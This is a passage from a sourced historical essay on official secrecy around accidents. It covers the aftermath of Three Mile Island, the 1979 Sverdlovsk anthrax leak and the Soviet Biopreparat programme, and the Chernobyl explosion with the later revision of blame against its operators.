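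The campaign group Beyond Nuclear rejects that verdict. Its *TMI Truth* (2014) accuses the plant's owners of "deliberate deception". The dispute is largely about whether managers understood a jump in pressure at 1:50 on the Wednesday afternoon, when hydrogen burned inside the reactor building. Managers said later that they had taken the reading for an instrument fault. If any of them recognised it as a hydrogen burn, they knew that the core was badly damaged and kept this from the state for a day or more. An NRC inquiry concluded that the company had not been fully forthcoming but had not withheld information on purpose, while staff of a House of Representatives committee reached a harsher view in 1981. The argument was still going in December 1984, when Three Mile Island Alert, a local citizens' group, submitted *Modified Prefiled Testimony of David H. Gamble* (Gamble, 1984), the testimony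 of a former NRC investigator who had worked on that question.

Even on the harsher view, state officials, reporters and two branches of the federal government were all trying to end the concealment, and it lasted days, compared with more than 12 years of silence at Rocky Flats.

### Health effects

The containment building kept in most of the radioactivity. About 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, compared with some 20,000 at Windscale, along with a much larger quantity of radioactive gases that disperse without settling on the ground. Officials estimated that the two million people living within 50 miles received an average dose of about 1 millirem. They put the highest possible dose at the plant's boundary at under 100 millirem, roughly what people in the area receive from natural sources in a year. Based on these figures, the Kemeny Commission expected either no additional cancers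 or too few to detect. It judged the main health effect to be mental stress, which was severe but short-lived for most people. *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI, cites more than a dozen epidemiological studies to support the association's view that the accident caused no injuries or deaths.

Critics dispute the dose estimates behind these conclusions. Radiation monitors in the plant's chimney went off the scale on the first day, so scientists had to estimate the release from a limited number of detectors around the site. In 1997 Steve Wing, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, reanalysed data that a Columbia University team had collected and found more lung cancer and leukaemia in areas where the plume had probably passed. He took this as evidence that doses had been much higher than officially estimated.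 The Columbia team had not attributed the increases to radiation. Over some 20 years, a University of Pittsburgh study followed about 32,000 people who had lived within five miles of the plant and found no consistent evidence of harm. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed about 2,000 residents' claims, ruling that the residents lacked evidence of sufficiently high doses.

In a co-written chapter on nuclear accidents and governments, Aaron Datesman argues that people should not simply trust official figures, since the governments that publish them share the blame for the accidents. He also suggests that long exposure to low doses may be more harmful than the authorities assume, but concedes that nobody has yet tested the idea rigorously. His point about trust is fair, but it applies less here than at Mayak, because independent researchers could obtain the data, publish a contrary finding and argue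 it in court. On balance, the studies suggest a very small effect, though the missing measurements from the first day leave some room for doubt.

### What changed

Eight days after the accident, the NRC sent instructions to every utility operating a Babcock and Wilcox reactor. *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) explained that the operators at Three Mile Island had apparently relied on the pressurizer level and so lost still more coolant. Its conditions for switching off the emergency pumps were close to those Dunn had proposed 13 months earlier. That spring the NRC also had the other operating Babcock and Wilcox reactors shut down for modifications. It kept the undamaged Unit 1 at Three Mile Island closed until October 1985.

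The Kemeny Commission heard sworn testimony in public and published its findings on 30 October 1979, seven months after the accident. It called for fundamental changes in the industry and above all in the attitudes of the NRC. It found that the regulator had concentrated on rare, dramatic equipment failures, such as the break of a huge pipe, had neglected small faults that depended on human judgement, and had come to treat compliance with its rules as proof of safety. The commission also found that the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience before its duty to protect the public, which comes close to a finding of regulatory capture. It recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five-member structure but gave the chairman more power and removed Hendrie from the post.

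The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained in *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI* that the commission had avoided clear answers and that the industry was relieved by the result. He had a point, since the commission declined to judge how safe is safe enough or whether the country should keep building reactors. But it criticized the regulator harshly.

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences until February 1980, then attached a long list of new requirements to them. Utilities had to train operators on simulators, rewrite emergency procedures around symptoms operators can see, redesign confusing control panels and install instruments that show whether a relief valve is really open. The NRC put inspectors at every site and required emergency plans for the surrounding ten miles. It also created an office to study reports from operating plants and look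 for precursors to accidents, and chose Michelson as its first director.

Some issues still took a long time to resolve. In July 1979, after newspapers reported on the warnings inside Babcock and Wilcox, NRC commissioner John Ahearne sent the agency's staff four questions about them. The reply to the last question, Denton's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* (1980), took six months.

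The utilities acted as well, partly because another accident at any one of them could have closed them all. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant, accredits training programmes and circulates lessons from incidents, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse. It gives its ratings to company executives but not to the public. This may make managers franker, but people who live near a badly rated plant do not learn of the rating.

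The criminal case took longest. Harold Hartman, a control room operator, told investigators that before the accident he and his colleagues had falsified tests of how much water was leaking from the primary circuit of Unit 2. A high enough leak rate would have required the company to shut the reactor down. The leaks also contributed to the accident. They had kept the pipe below the relief valve hot for weeks, so on 28 March the operators discounted a high temperature there that might have shown them the valve was open. A federal grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison in November 1983. In February 1984 the company pleaded guilty to one charge and no contest to six others. It paid a $45,000 fine and put $1 million into emergency planning, a modest penalty compared with the accident itself, which had nearly ruined the company.

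A real test of the new training came at Davis-Besse on 9 June 1985. The plant was running at 90 per cent power when it lost all its feedwater, and its relief valve failed to close, as it had in the first incident eight years earlier. This time the operators were better prepared. They shut the valve behind the faulty one and restored the water supply within minutes, and the core was unharmed.

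## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak and Biopreparat

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The same day, American officials told reporters that the hydrogen bubble at Three Mile Island had shrunk. The Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on infected meat and never withdrew that explanation. It had more to hide than the managers of the weapons plants that had accidents in 1957, because it had signed a treaty banning the work that the Sverdlovsk plant was almost certainly doing.

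### Biopreparat and the army

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs as weapons. The Soviet Union signed it that year and ratified it in 1975, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. In April 1974, the government founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian agency for making medicines. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes its main function as developing and producing weapons from viruses, bacteria and toxins, at more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan. Ken Alibek, born Kanatjan Alibekov, was Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992. He was an army colonel but never wore his uniform, and one of his two identity documents described him as a civilian employee.

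Biopreparat's cover held up well because it was partly true. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the former British defence intelligence officer said that some of the organisation's 50 or so establishments did legitimate work, although the military budget paid for the whole network.

The Ministry of Defence, not Biopreparat, directly ran Compound 19, the plant in Sverdlovsk, along with several other plants. In Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek said there were about 20 tons of plague at the ministry's plant in Kirov, about 20 tons of smallpox at Zagorsk, near Moscow, and continuous production of anthrax at Sverdlovsk. Biopreparat developed weapons for the ministry, which its staff called "the Customer". Foreign inspectors eventually entered some of Biopreparat's institutes, but never Compound 19, so most of what outsiders know about the leak comes from victims, local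 doctors and former officials.

### Nine days without a diagnosis

A plant that makes anthrax as a fine powder needs filters on its exhaust pipes. Alibek told Frontline that one shift took a filter out and did not put it back, and that the next shift started production without it. He was working elsewhere at the time. But according to a New York Times article reprinted by NZ Herald, Sverdlovsk journalist Alexander Pashkov traced a retired counterintelligence officer who said telephone intercepts at the plant had revealed the same mistake.

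Alibek thought the staff had probably noticed the missing filter within an hour and a half. The military did not notify the civilian authorities. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that hospital officials were told only to prepare for an outbreak of some infectious disease.

The first people downwind fell ill on 4 April. Raisa Smirnova, who worked at a ceramics factory south of the plant, remembered a colleague asking why her hands were blue. She spent a week unconscious in hospital. Faina Abramova, a local pathologist, recognised anthrax when she examined one of the dead. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* describes her whispering the diagnosis to a younger colleague, Lev Grinberg, as they danced at a reception. He was stunned, and wondered where in Sverdlovsk anthrax could have come from. Laboratory tests confirmed the diagnosis on 11 April, nine days after the release.

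The delay probably led to avoidable deaths. Antibiotics can stop inhaled anthrax if patients take them early enough, and the most common interval between exposure and illness in Sverdlovsk was nine or ten days. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) lists 66 deaths, at least 41 of them after 11 April. If the plant had warned the city's hospitals on 2 April, doctors could have given antibiotics to people downwind before most victims fell ill.

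Once they knew the disease was anthrax, the civilian authorities sent suspected cases to a single hospital, gave tetracycline to patients' families and offered a vaccine to 59,000 people in the worst-hit district, about 80 per cent of whom took at least one dose. Fire brigades washed down buildings and trees. But newspapers and posters warned people about uninspected meat and sick animals, and guards on the roads from the south confiscated and burned meat. The public therefore learned fairly quickly that there was anthrax in the city, but not that it had come through the air.

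### The meat story

The official explanation, contaminated meat, had some basis. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city died of it that April. Local specialists still rejected the explanation. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," recalled Viktor Romanenko, who worked in the city's epidemiological service. He said the timing and pattern of the cases pointed to a single airborne release. He and his colleagues nevertheless spent months seizing and testing meat.

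The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated records from hospitals and public health offices. Before Smirnova could go home, its agents gave her a document to sign that barred her from discussing the events for 25 years. When a New York Times correspondent telephoned a local newspaper, the editor told his staff to stop answering long-distance calls. Without the free press that Sen describes, Romanenko had no way to make public what he knew.

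Alibek attributed the lie to the treaty and to fear of how people would react if they learned that carelessness at a military plant had killed their neighbours. Guriev and Treisman's model of dictatorship would predict the second motive.

The KGB took the autopsy reports but left the tissue samples. Abramova and Grinberg kept tissue from 42 victims in paraffin blocks, along with notes on how the organs had looked, according to *How the Russians poisoned their own* (Connor, 1993) in the Independent. Grinberg said the KGB never contacted him about the samples.

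### Why some American scientists believed it

According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report of a germ accident in October 1979, six months after the leak. Early in 1980 the newspaper named anthrax and put the dead at about a thousand, which was far too high. American analysts went back to satellite images from the previous spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. The American embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, and within days the Soviet authorities replied that people had eaten infected meat from the black market.

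The analysts were right about the source, but specialists then believed that inhaled anthrax caused illness within about six days, and people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. The analysts supposed that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the cloud.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He pointed out that it contained no sign of the intestinal cases that this theory required, and that most of it came second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration later weakened its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of spreading a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that investigators could not substantiate.

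Meselson's doubts were reasonable, but he then put too much trust in the Soviet version. He met Soviet doctors in Moscow in 1986 and arranged for some of them to speak in the United States in 1988. They reported 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. The Soviet side argued that so many victims were men because the male head of a household received the largest portion of meat. Connor quotes Meselson writing in 1988 that there had been "no evidence of inhalatory anthrax". In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. The 1994 paper describes his group's view more mildly, as an impression that the Soviet doctors had made a plausible case but needed more evidence.

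Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate who also went to Moscow in 1986, agreed with Meselson and judged the Soviet account very likely to be true. Both men were relying on data that the Soviet authorities had selected and qualified doctors had presented, and they had no way of knowing what the KGB had removed. But Meselson kept asking to see the city for himself. He had first asked in 1983, as he recounts in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson 1993).

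### Where the victims were on 2 April

The secret came out as the Soviet state weakened. In August 1990 the weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* blamed the military plant and called for an inquiry. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President George Bush that the American accusations were correct. Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. Asked why he had kept quiet, he answered that nobody had asked him. On 27 May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". Official disclosure of the true cause therefore took 13 years and almost two months.

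His admission did not settle the matter, because he gave few details and the chairman of his own committee on biological disarmament soon expressed doubt about it. Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and began with the tissue that the pathologists had saved. Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues (1993), in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak*, found that all 42 victims had bleeding and dead tissue in the lymph nodes of the chest, where inhaled spores first multiply. Only nine had bleeding in the abdominal lymph nodes. Most victims also had damaged intestines, which helps to explain the Soviet diagnosis, but the evidence suggested that the bacteria had reached them through the blood. One of the co-authors, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated patients in 1979 and was among the doctors who met Meselson in Moscow in 1986.

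The autopsies showed how people had caught the disease but not where, so the team needed to find out where each victim had spent the day. Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist and Meselson's wife, led interviews with survivors and relatives of the dead. The team also used gravestones, hospital lists and a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. After removing three names for lack of medical evidence and adding one unidentified man, the team counted 77 cases, 66 of them fatal.

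The team knew where 66 of the 77 patients lived and worked. Using mainly their daytime locations, it placed 60 of them in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.

Five reservists who lived and worked outside the strip helped to date the leak. They had attended classes at Compound 32, an army base beside Compound 19, that began at 8:30 on the morning of Monday 2 April, and they went home each evening. According to the city airport's records, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day, but fewer than 2 per cent of readings for the rest of April showed a wind from that direction. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay on the same line beyond the city, the farthest of them 50 kilometres from the plant, and the sheep there had breathed the same cloud as the people.

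It is hard to see how contaminated meat could produce this pattern. The dates also suggest that Alibek misremembered the filter coming off on a Friday night and being missing only briefly, since the reservists had not yet arrived by then. Incubation periods of up to 43 days explained the later cases without the American theory that those victims had eaten infected meat.

Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of anthrax had escaped. The range is wide because experiments on monkeys gave different results for how many spores cause a fatal infection. The amount matters because the plant's officials claimed to have been developing a vaccine, which the treaty allowed, and a small release would fit that claim. American weapons specialists thought the estimate far too low. The Defense Intelligence Agency had put the release at up to 10 kilograms, and Alibek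 put it at no more than 100 grams. The amount is still uncertain, but Yeltsin and Alibek both said that the plant was working on weapons. Alibek may have wanted to impress his American hosts, but Yeltsin had less reason to incriminate the army because he depended on it.

Alibek also said that tens or even hundreds of thousands of people might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. The higher figure is implausible. About 1 to 2 per cent of the workers at the ceramics factory fell ill. The same rate across the whole city would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and a narrow plume would have reached only part of the city.

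### What the programme learned

Yeltsin said that after learning of the weapons work he went to the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, who telephoned the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin believed that this had happened, but later found that the laboratories had moved to another region. Wampler and Blanton report that a new plant at Stepnogorsk, in a remote part of Kazakhstan, took over anthrax production. Alibek developed a form there three times as lethal as Sverdlovsk's, and the plant could make an estimated 300 tons in 220 days.

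The army had learned not to make anthrax in a large city, and as of 1994 Meselson and colleagues knew of no further human cases in the region. But the weapons work continued, as did the secrecy that had kept doctors from being warned. The programme had already harmed civilians in 1971, when a smallpox outbreak followed a field test on an island in the Aral Sea. The outbreak made ten people ill, killed three, and became widely known only in 2002.

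If Yeltsin's account is accurate, central command did not work as its advocates expect, because Andropov, one of the most powerful men in the country, ordered a halt and the work carried on elsewhere. He may never have meant to end it. Either way, Soviet citizens had no newspaper, court or parliament that could check whether the plants had closed.

### The American programme

The United States had also worked on biological weapons, largely in secret, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. Its armed forces exposed their own citizens, though deliberately and with germs they believed to be harmless. In September 1950 the Navy sprayed the bacterium *Serratia marcescens* from a boat to test the San Francisco area's vulnerability to attack. According to *Insects as disease vectors*, the mist reached nearly all of the roughly one million inhabitants, and some people developed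 respiratory illnesses and a few died, but it is uncertain whether the Navy's bacteria were responsible. Another test released bacteria in the New York subway. Alibek said that Soviet scientists ran similar tests in metro systems in the 1980s.

Americans learned of the San Francisco test only in the 1970s, more than 20 years after it took place, a longer delay than at Sverdlovsk. Nobody had asked the residents for their consent. Newspaper reports and a Senate hearing made the test public while the state responsible for it was still intact, whereas Pashkov attributed the Soviet disclosure to "the collapse of the Union".

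By then the United States had already ended its offensive programme. President Richard Nixon announced the decision in November 1969, before the treaty existed and without asking the Soviet Union to do the same. Davis attributed it to broad political reasons and a hope that other countries would follow, and denied the common belief that the weapons had not worked. Public anger over the San Francisco test cannot have forced the decision, because the test was not disclosed until after Nixon had ended the programme. Nixon's decision was the kind of quick decision from the top that people often credit to one-party states.

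### Defectors and inspectors

The Soviet programme grew through the 1970s and 1980s while Western intelligence services suspected it but lacked proof. In the autumn of 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Davis, who helped question him over several months, said the British had known "quite a lot of the bones" but little detail about weapons. Pasechnik described a nationwide network that was preparing plague and smallpox for use against large civilian populations. In April 1990 the British and American ambassadors presented the charges to the Soviet Foreign Ministry.

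A British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Their hosts used up time with long speeches and allowed no video. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis entered a dark steel chamber, and the staff told him the light did not work. When a colleague passed him a torch, one of the hosts gripped his hand and would not let go. The inner door was heavily dented, consistent with scientists setting off explosives inside to spread germs, but the staff blamed workmen with a hammer. At the Vector institute in Siberia, the visitors asked about smallpox, and the hosts held up the tour for about an hour while they telephoned for instructions.

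Alibek joined Soviet officials on a return visit to the United States in December 1991, firmly believing that the Americans still had a weapons programme. He saw abandoned buildings, and at Pine Bluff in Arkansas the old equipment was rusting. He told his superiors that the Americans had no programme. But according to Alibek, General Valentin Yevstigneyev, who ran the army's side of the Soviet work, had warned his subordinates that he would fire them if they found no evidence of one. Alibek resigned within weeks and left for the United States in 1992, where he gave the government its first comprehensive account of the Soviet programme.

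Alibek believed that the Soviet Union would have dismantled the programme by the mid-1980s if Washington had pressed as hard in 1979 as it did in 1990, and he partly blamed the scientists who had doubted the intelligence. His view seems too confident, because in 1980 the Americans had rumours and satellite pictures, whereas by 1990 they had a witness from inside the programme and faced a weaker Soviet government.

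Yeltsin banned the programme in 1992 and promised higher pensions to the bereaved families in Sverdlovsk, who apparently never received them. The military did not accept his account of the outbreak. Yevstigneyev was promoted, and in 1998 he told an interviewer that, according to a computer analysis, sabotage was the most likely cause.

Alibek counted at least four military plants that Russia had never opened to visitors, and Frontline reported that Compound 19 was still closed to Western inspectors. NTI's *Risky Business* describes satellite images of extensive building at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk, where Alibek said the army had stored smallpox. The building would fit a laboratory for the most dangerous germs. The American government concluded in 2021 that Russia still had an offensive programme, according to NDU Press (2023). An American report covered by The Washington Times (2025)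 said Russia was extensively modernising Soviet-era sites, including the one at Sergiyev Posad. Russia denies having an offensive programme. Satellite images cannot show what scientists do inside a building, but American analysts were right about Compound 19 in 1980 on similar evidence.

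## Chernobyl, 1986

At 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. About 30 plant workers and firefighters died, most of them from radiation sickness over the following months, and radioactive material drifted across much of Europe. The Soviet government kept up its false account of the Sverdlovsk deaths for 13 years, but it could hide Chernobyl for less than three days because other countries could measure the fallout.

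The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first reported on the accident in the IAEA's *INSAG Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986). It revised its conclusions in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). INSAG-7 also contains the findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg, which finished its work in 1991.

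### Why steam raised the power

In a nuclear chain reaction, uranium atoms release neutrons as they split, and these neutrons split further atoms. Slow neutrons do this far more readily than fast ones. In most Western reactors the cooling water slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. Chernobyl's reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type of which 15 had entered service. They used graphite blocks to slow the neutrons and water in separate tubes to carry off the heat. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it turned to steam it absorbed fewer, so more neutrons remained to split uranium and the power rose, which produced more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a "void" being a steam bubble.

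At high power, the steam effect was outweighed because uranium fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting as it heats up. According to INSAG-1, the reactor was dangerous below about 20 per cent of full power, where the steam effect was stronger.

Physicists measure the neutron surplus in a chain reaction in units of beta, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge after a delay. Below one beta, the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons and changes slowly enough for people and machines to control it. Above one beta, it can run on the immediate neutrons alone, and the power may multiply many times within a second. The RBMK's designers calculated that a complete loss of water would briefly add about two beta, after which the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave about five beta and no shutdown.

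Part of the gap came from trying to produce cheap electricity. A new RBMK core contained fixed neutron absorbers, which plants removed as the fuel aged so they could get more energy from it. At the Leningrad plant's first reactor, the steam effect was slightly negative with 211 absorbers and about plus five beta with 32. Chernobyl's reactor 4 had one absorber left on the night of the accident.

### Why the shutdown button added power

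Operators slow a reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing control rods into the core. In most RBMK rods, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. When a rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod began its 18-second descent, the graphite pushed out that water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the power at the bottom of the core rose before the absorbing part arrived.

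This did little harm if enough rods were already partly inserted. Operators tracked a reserve, expressed as the equivalent number of rods still in the core, and their rules required at least 15. They understood that the reserve helped spread the power evenly, but nobody had explained that the emergency shutdown also depended on it. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and needed 10 to 15 minutes for each result. Shteynberg's commission found that with a reserve of seven rods, an emergency shutdown would add to the chain reaction for the first eight seconds.

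### The test

If a plant loses its outside electricity, its cooling pumps depend on diesel generators, which take time to start. The test was meant to show that a turbine still spinning under its own momentum could power the pumps in the meantime. It should have been part of the start-up checks, but the plant had brought reactor 4 into service in December 1983 without it. Similar tests in 1982, 1984 and 1985 had failed.

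The crew began reducing power early on 25 April. At 2 p.m. they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The electricity grid controller in Kyiv then asked them to wait, so the reactor ran at half power until 11:10 p.m. with the emergency cooling still off.

At 12:28 a.m., while an operator was switching between two control systems, the power fell to about 30 megawatts of heat, roughly 1 per cent of the maximum. INSAG-1 called this an operator error, but the later commission could not determine the cause. At low power a reactor accumulates xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, and the crew had to pull out most of the control rods to overcome it. By about 1 a.m. they had reached 200 megawatts, well below the planned 700 to 1,000, and they decided to go ahead with the test. They also switched on two extra pumps. The water entering the core was now so close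 to boiling that a small rise in power would have produced a great deal of steam.

At 1:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine, and the pumps it was driving began to slow. According to Shteynberg's commission, no reading over the next 36 seconds gave the operators reason to intervene. At 1:23:40 one of them pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission never learned.

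The rods started down and the power surged at the bottom of the core. Alarms for excessive power came on three seconds later. Soviet experts calculated that the reactor reached 100 times its full power within four seconds of the button press. The fuel shattered, and steam lifted a cover plate weighing at least 1,000 tonnes, breaking every cooling tube and jamming the rods partway down. A second explosion followed two or three seconds later, perhaps caused by hydrogen. The reactor had no full containment building like the one that had held at Three Mile Island. Large releases continued for about nine days while the graphite burned. INSAG-1 estimated them at 50 million curies, excluding gases that do not settle on the ground, with an error of up to 50 percent either way.

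### Who knew about the faults

An RBMK had come close to showing the same behaviour more than ten years earlier. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel was destroyed at the Leningrad plant and radioactivity escaped. The operators had been running with a reserve well below 15 rods. Officially the cause was a manufacturing defect in the tube. But in May 1976 a commission set up by the ministry responsible for the reactor's design recommended work on the steam effect and on the speed of the emergency shutdown. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The plants did not get one until after 1986.

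Physicists discovered the rod fault by experiment in November and December 1983, while starting up the first reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might speed up the reaction, and that closer study would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief designer wrote to all the RBMK plants that he intended to limit the number of rods that operators could withdraw completely. Nobody put the limit into the operating instructions, and INSAG-7 concludes that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

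The KGB, the Soviet secret police, kept informants at Chernobyl. *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster*, an essay in the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes several of the agency's memos. One from 1973 reported poor concrete and steel, and another from 1978 described gross violations of construction standards. In May 1983 a lieutenant colonel called the station's reactors the most dangerous "with regards to their future use", and reports in 1984 described technical flaws in them. This system gathered bad news fairly well without a free press, but the KGB's reports went to officials who could ignore them without anyone finding out.

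Several things kept the information from the operators. After the Leningrad accident, officials blamed a faulty tube, which gave operators nothing to learn from. The reactor's design belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made the country's nuclear weapons, while Chernobyl belonged to the Ministry of Power, and the two ministries shared little information. The designers knew the faults existed but had never calculated how bad the consequences could be, and many specialists assumed the dangerous conditions would never arise. In 1985 the power minister, Anatoly Mayorets, ruled that information about harm caused by the energy industry was unsuitable for publication. Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, Anatoly Dyatlov, later testified that nobody had told him about accidents at similar reactors.

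A full explanation would also have exposed the designers. Soviet safety rules required them to list every way a reactor broke the rules and get permission for each. Shteynberg's commission found that the RBMK violated at least nine articles and that the designers had listed none of the violations, so officially there was nothing to warn operators about. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry that had designed the reactor.

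American specialists had also failed to pass on warnings of a known danger after Davis-Besse, but they had only 18 months before it led to an accident. Soviet specialists had ten years, and more than one ministry and institute knew the facts.

### What people were told

Pripyat, the town built for the plant's workers, lay about three kilometres from the reactor. On the day of the explosion, the energy ministry told the Communist Party's Central Committee that the fire had been out since 5 a.m. The roof fires were out, but the graphite was still burning. The health ministry decided that evacuation was unnecessary. The order to leave came about 36 hours after the explosion, and buses took away some 45,000 people who had spent a warm spring weekend under the plume. Over the next weeks, the authorities evacuated everyone within 30 kilometres of the plant. INSAG-1 puts the number of evacuees at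 135,000, none of whom developed radiation sickness, though later counts are nearer 116,000.

On the morning of Monday 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden. The Swedes first suspected a leak of their own, then worked out from the mixture of radioactive substances and the wind direction that the source was a reactor in the Soviet Union. Soviet officials initially told Swedish diplomats that they knew of no accident. At 9 that evening, about 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that the injured were receiving help and that a government commission was at work. The announcement gave no advice to people living nearby.

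Three days later the May Day parades went ahead, including in Kyiv, about 100 kilometres south of the plant, where radiation had begun to rise the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, first spoke about the accident on television on 14 May, 18 days after it happened. A document circulated by the IAEA quotes him drawing lessons about the reliability of technology and about "discipline, order and organization".

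The Soviet authorities' silence did the most harm through contaminated milk. Radioactive iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so children could have avoided much of the dose by not drinking fresh milk for a few weeks. The authorities did ban some foods, but the physicists Alexander Shlyakhter and Richard Wilson, quoted in Reason, report that officials in south-eastern Belarus stopped citizens from warning children about milk, saying this might cause panic. British officials had restricted milk after the Windscale fire and explained why. Doctors later found about 19,000 cases of thyroid cancer in people from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus who had been under 18 in 1986. Polish researchers estimated in 2024 that radioactive iodine had caused about a quarter of them.

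In July 1986 a KGB memo classified the causes of the accident, the amount and composition of the radioactive release, and figures on related illness. This secrecy still makes the total effect on health hard to establish. The International Agency for Research on Cancer projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. A Greenpeace-backed estimate of 985,000 deaths by 2004 is far higher than most researchers find plausible.

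### The report to Vienna

A month after that memo, from 25 to 29 August, a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented its findings to more than 500 experts in Vienna. It was the most the Soviet Union had ever disclosed about a nuclear accident, and it came four months after Chernobyl. The government had still not admitted the Kyshtym explosion of 1957. The delegation described the steam effect, the course of the fire and the doses people had received. INSAG called the presentation "frank and open", but the delegation did not mention that the control rods could add power.

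The Soviet leadership had known about the problems with the reactor's design since early May. On 1 May V. P. Volkov, who headed the Kurchatov Institute's group on RBMK safety, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design of the core had caused the accident, not the staff. Volkov wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. Experts from the Ministry of Power reached a similar view by the end of the month. In June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings that reduced the causes to operator errors. His institute had scientific responsibility for the reactor, so he had an obvious interest in the result.

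INSAG accepted the Soviet account because it was plausible and nobody in Vienna had evidence against it. INSAG-1 called the operators' "errors and violations of procedures" the major factors in the accident. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced Dyatlov to ten years in prison, of which he served three.

Western analysts who tried to simulate the power surge found that steam alone did not easily account for it. They looked for another mechanism and identified the control rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect at a second Vienna conference in the autumn of 1987, nearly four years after the Ignalina tests. Shteynberg's commission then reviewed each charge against the operators, and INSAG-7 accepted many of the commission's findings.

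| Charge against the crew | INSAG-1, 1986 | INSAG-7, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | Safety procedures forbade it | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| Using all eight main pumps | A violation | No document forbade it, though some pumps exceeded their permitted flow |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling | A violation that played no part in the explosion | The chief engineer could authorise it and did, but leaving it off for 11 hours showed a poor attitude to safety |
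| Blocking the automatic shutdown when the turbines stopped | A crucial violation, since this shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required it at low power, and the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Keeping too few rods in the core | A violation, and the crew should have stopped at once | A violation, but the crew probably did not know the figure or why it mattered |

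As further evidence against the original verdict, Shteynberg's commission cited psychologists who had studied Chernobyl's staff and found them typical of Soviet nuclear plants. It also noted that the same conditions could have arisen without any mistake. If an RBMK automatically cut its power after a fault on the grid, its reserve could fall below 15 rods within about an hour, and a shutdown at that point might have ended the same way.

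INSAG still judged the crew's actions to be badly mistaken, above all because they changed the test on the spot when they knew the reactor was not in the planned state. Dyatlov never accepted this. In a reply published by Nuclear Engineering International, he argued that INSAG-7 was still wrong about how the extra pumps had affected the cooling water. INSAG-7 seems the more reliable of the two INSAG reports, since it drew on the design documents and five more years of calculations. INSAG itself thought that the exact trigger might never be known and that it hardly mattered, because the rods should not have had such a fault.

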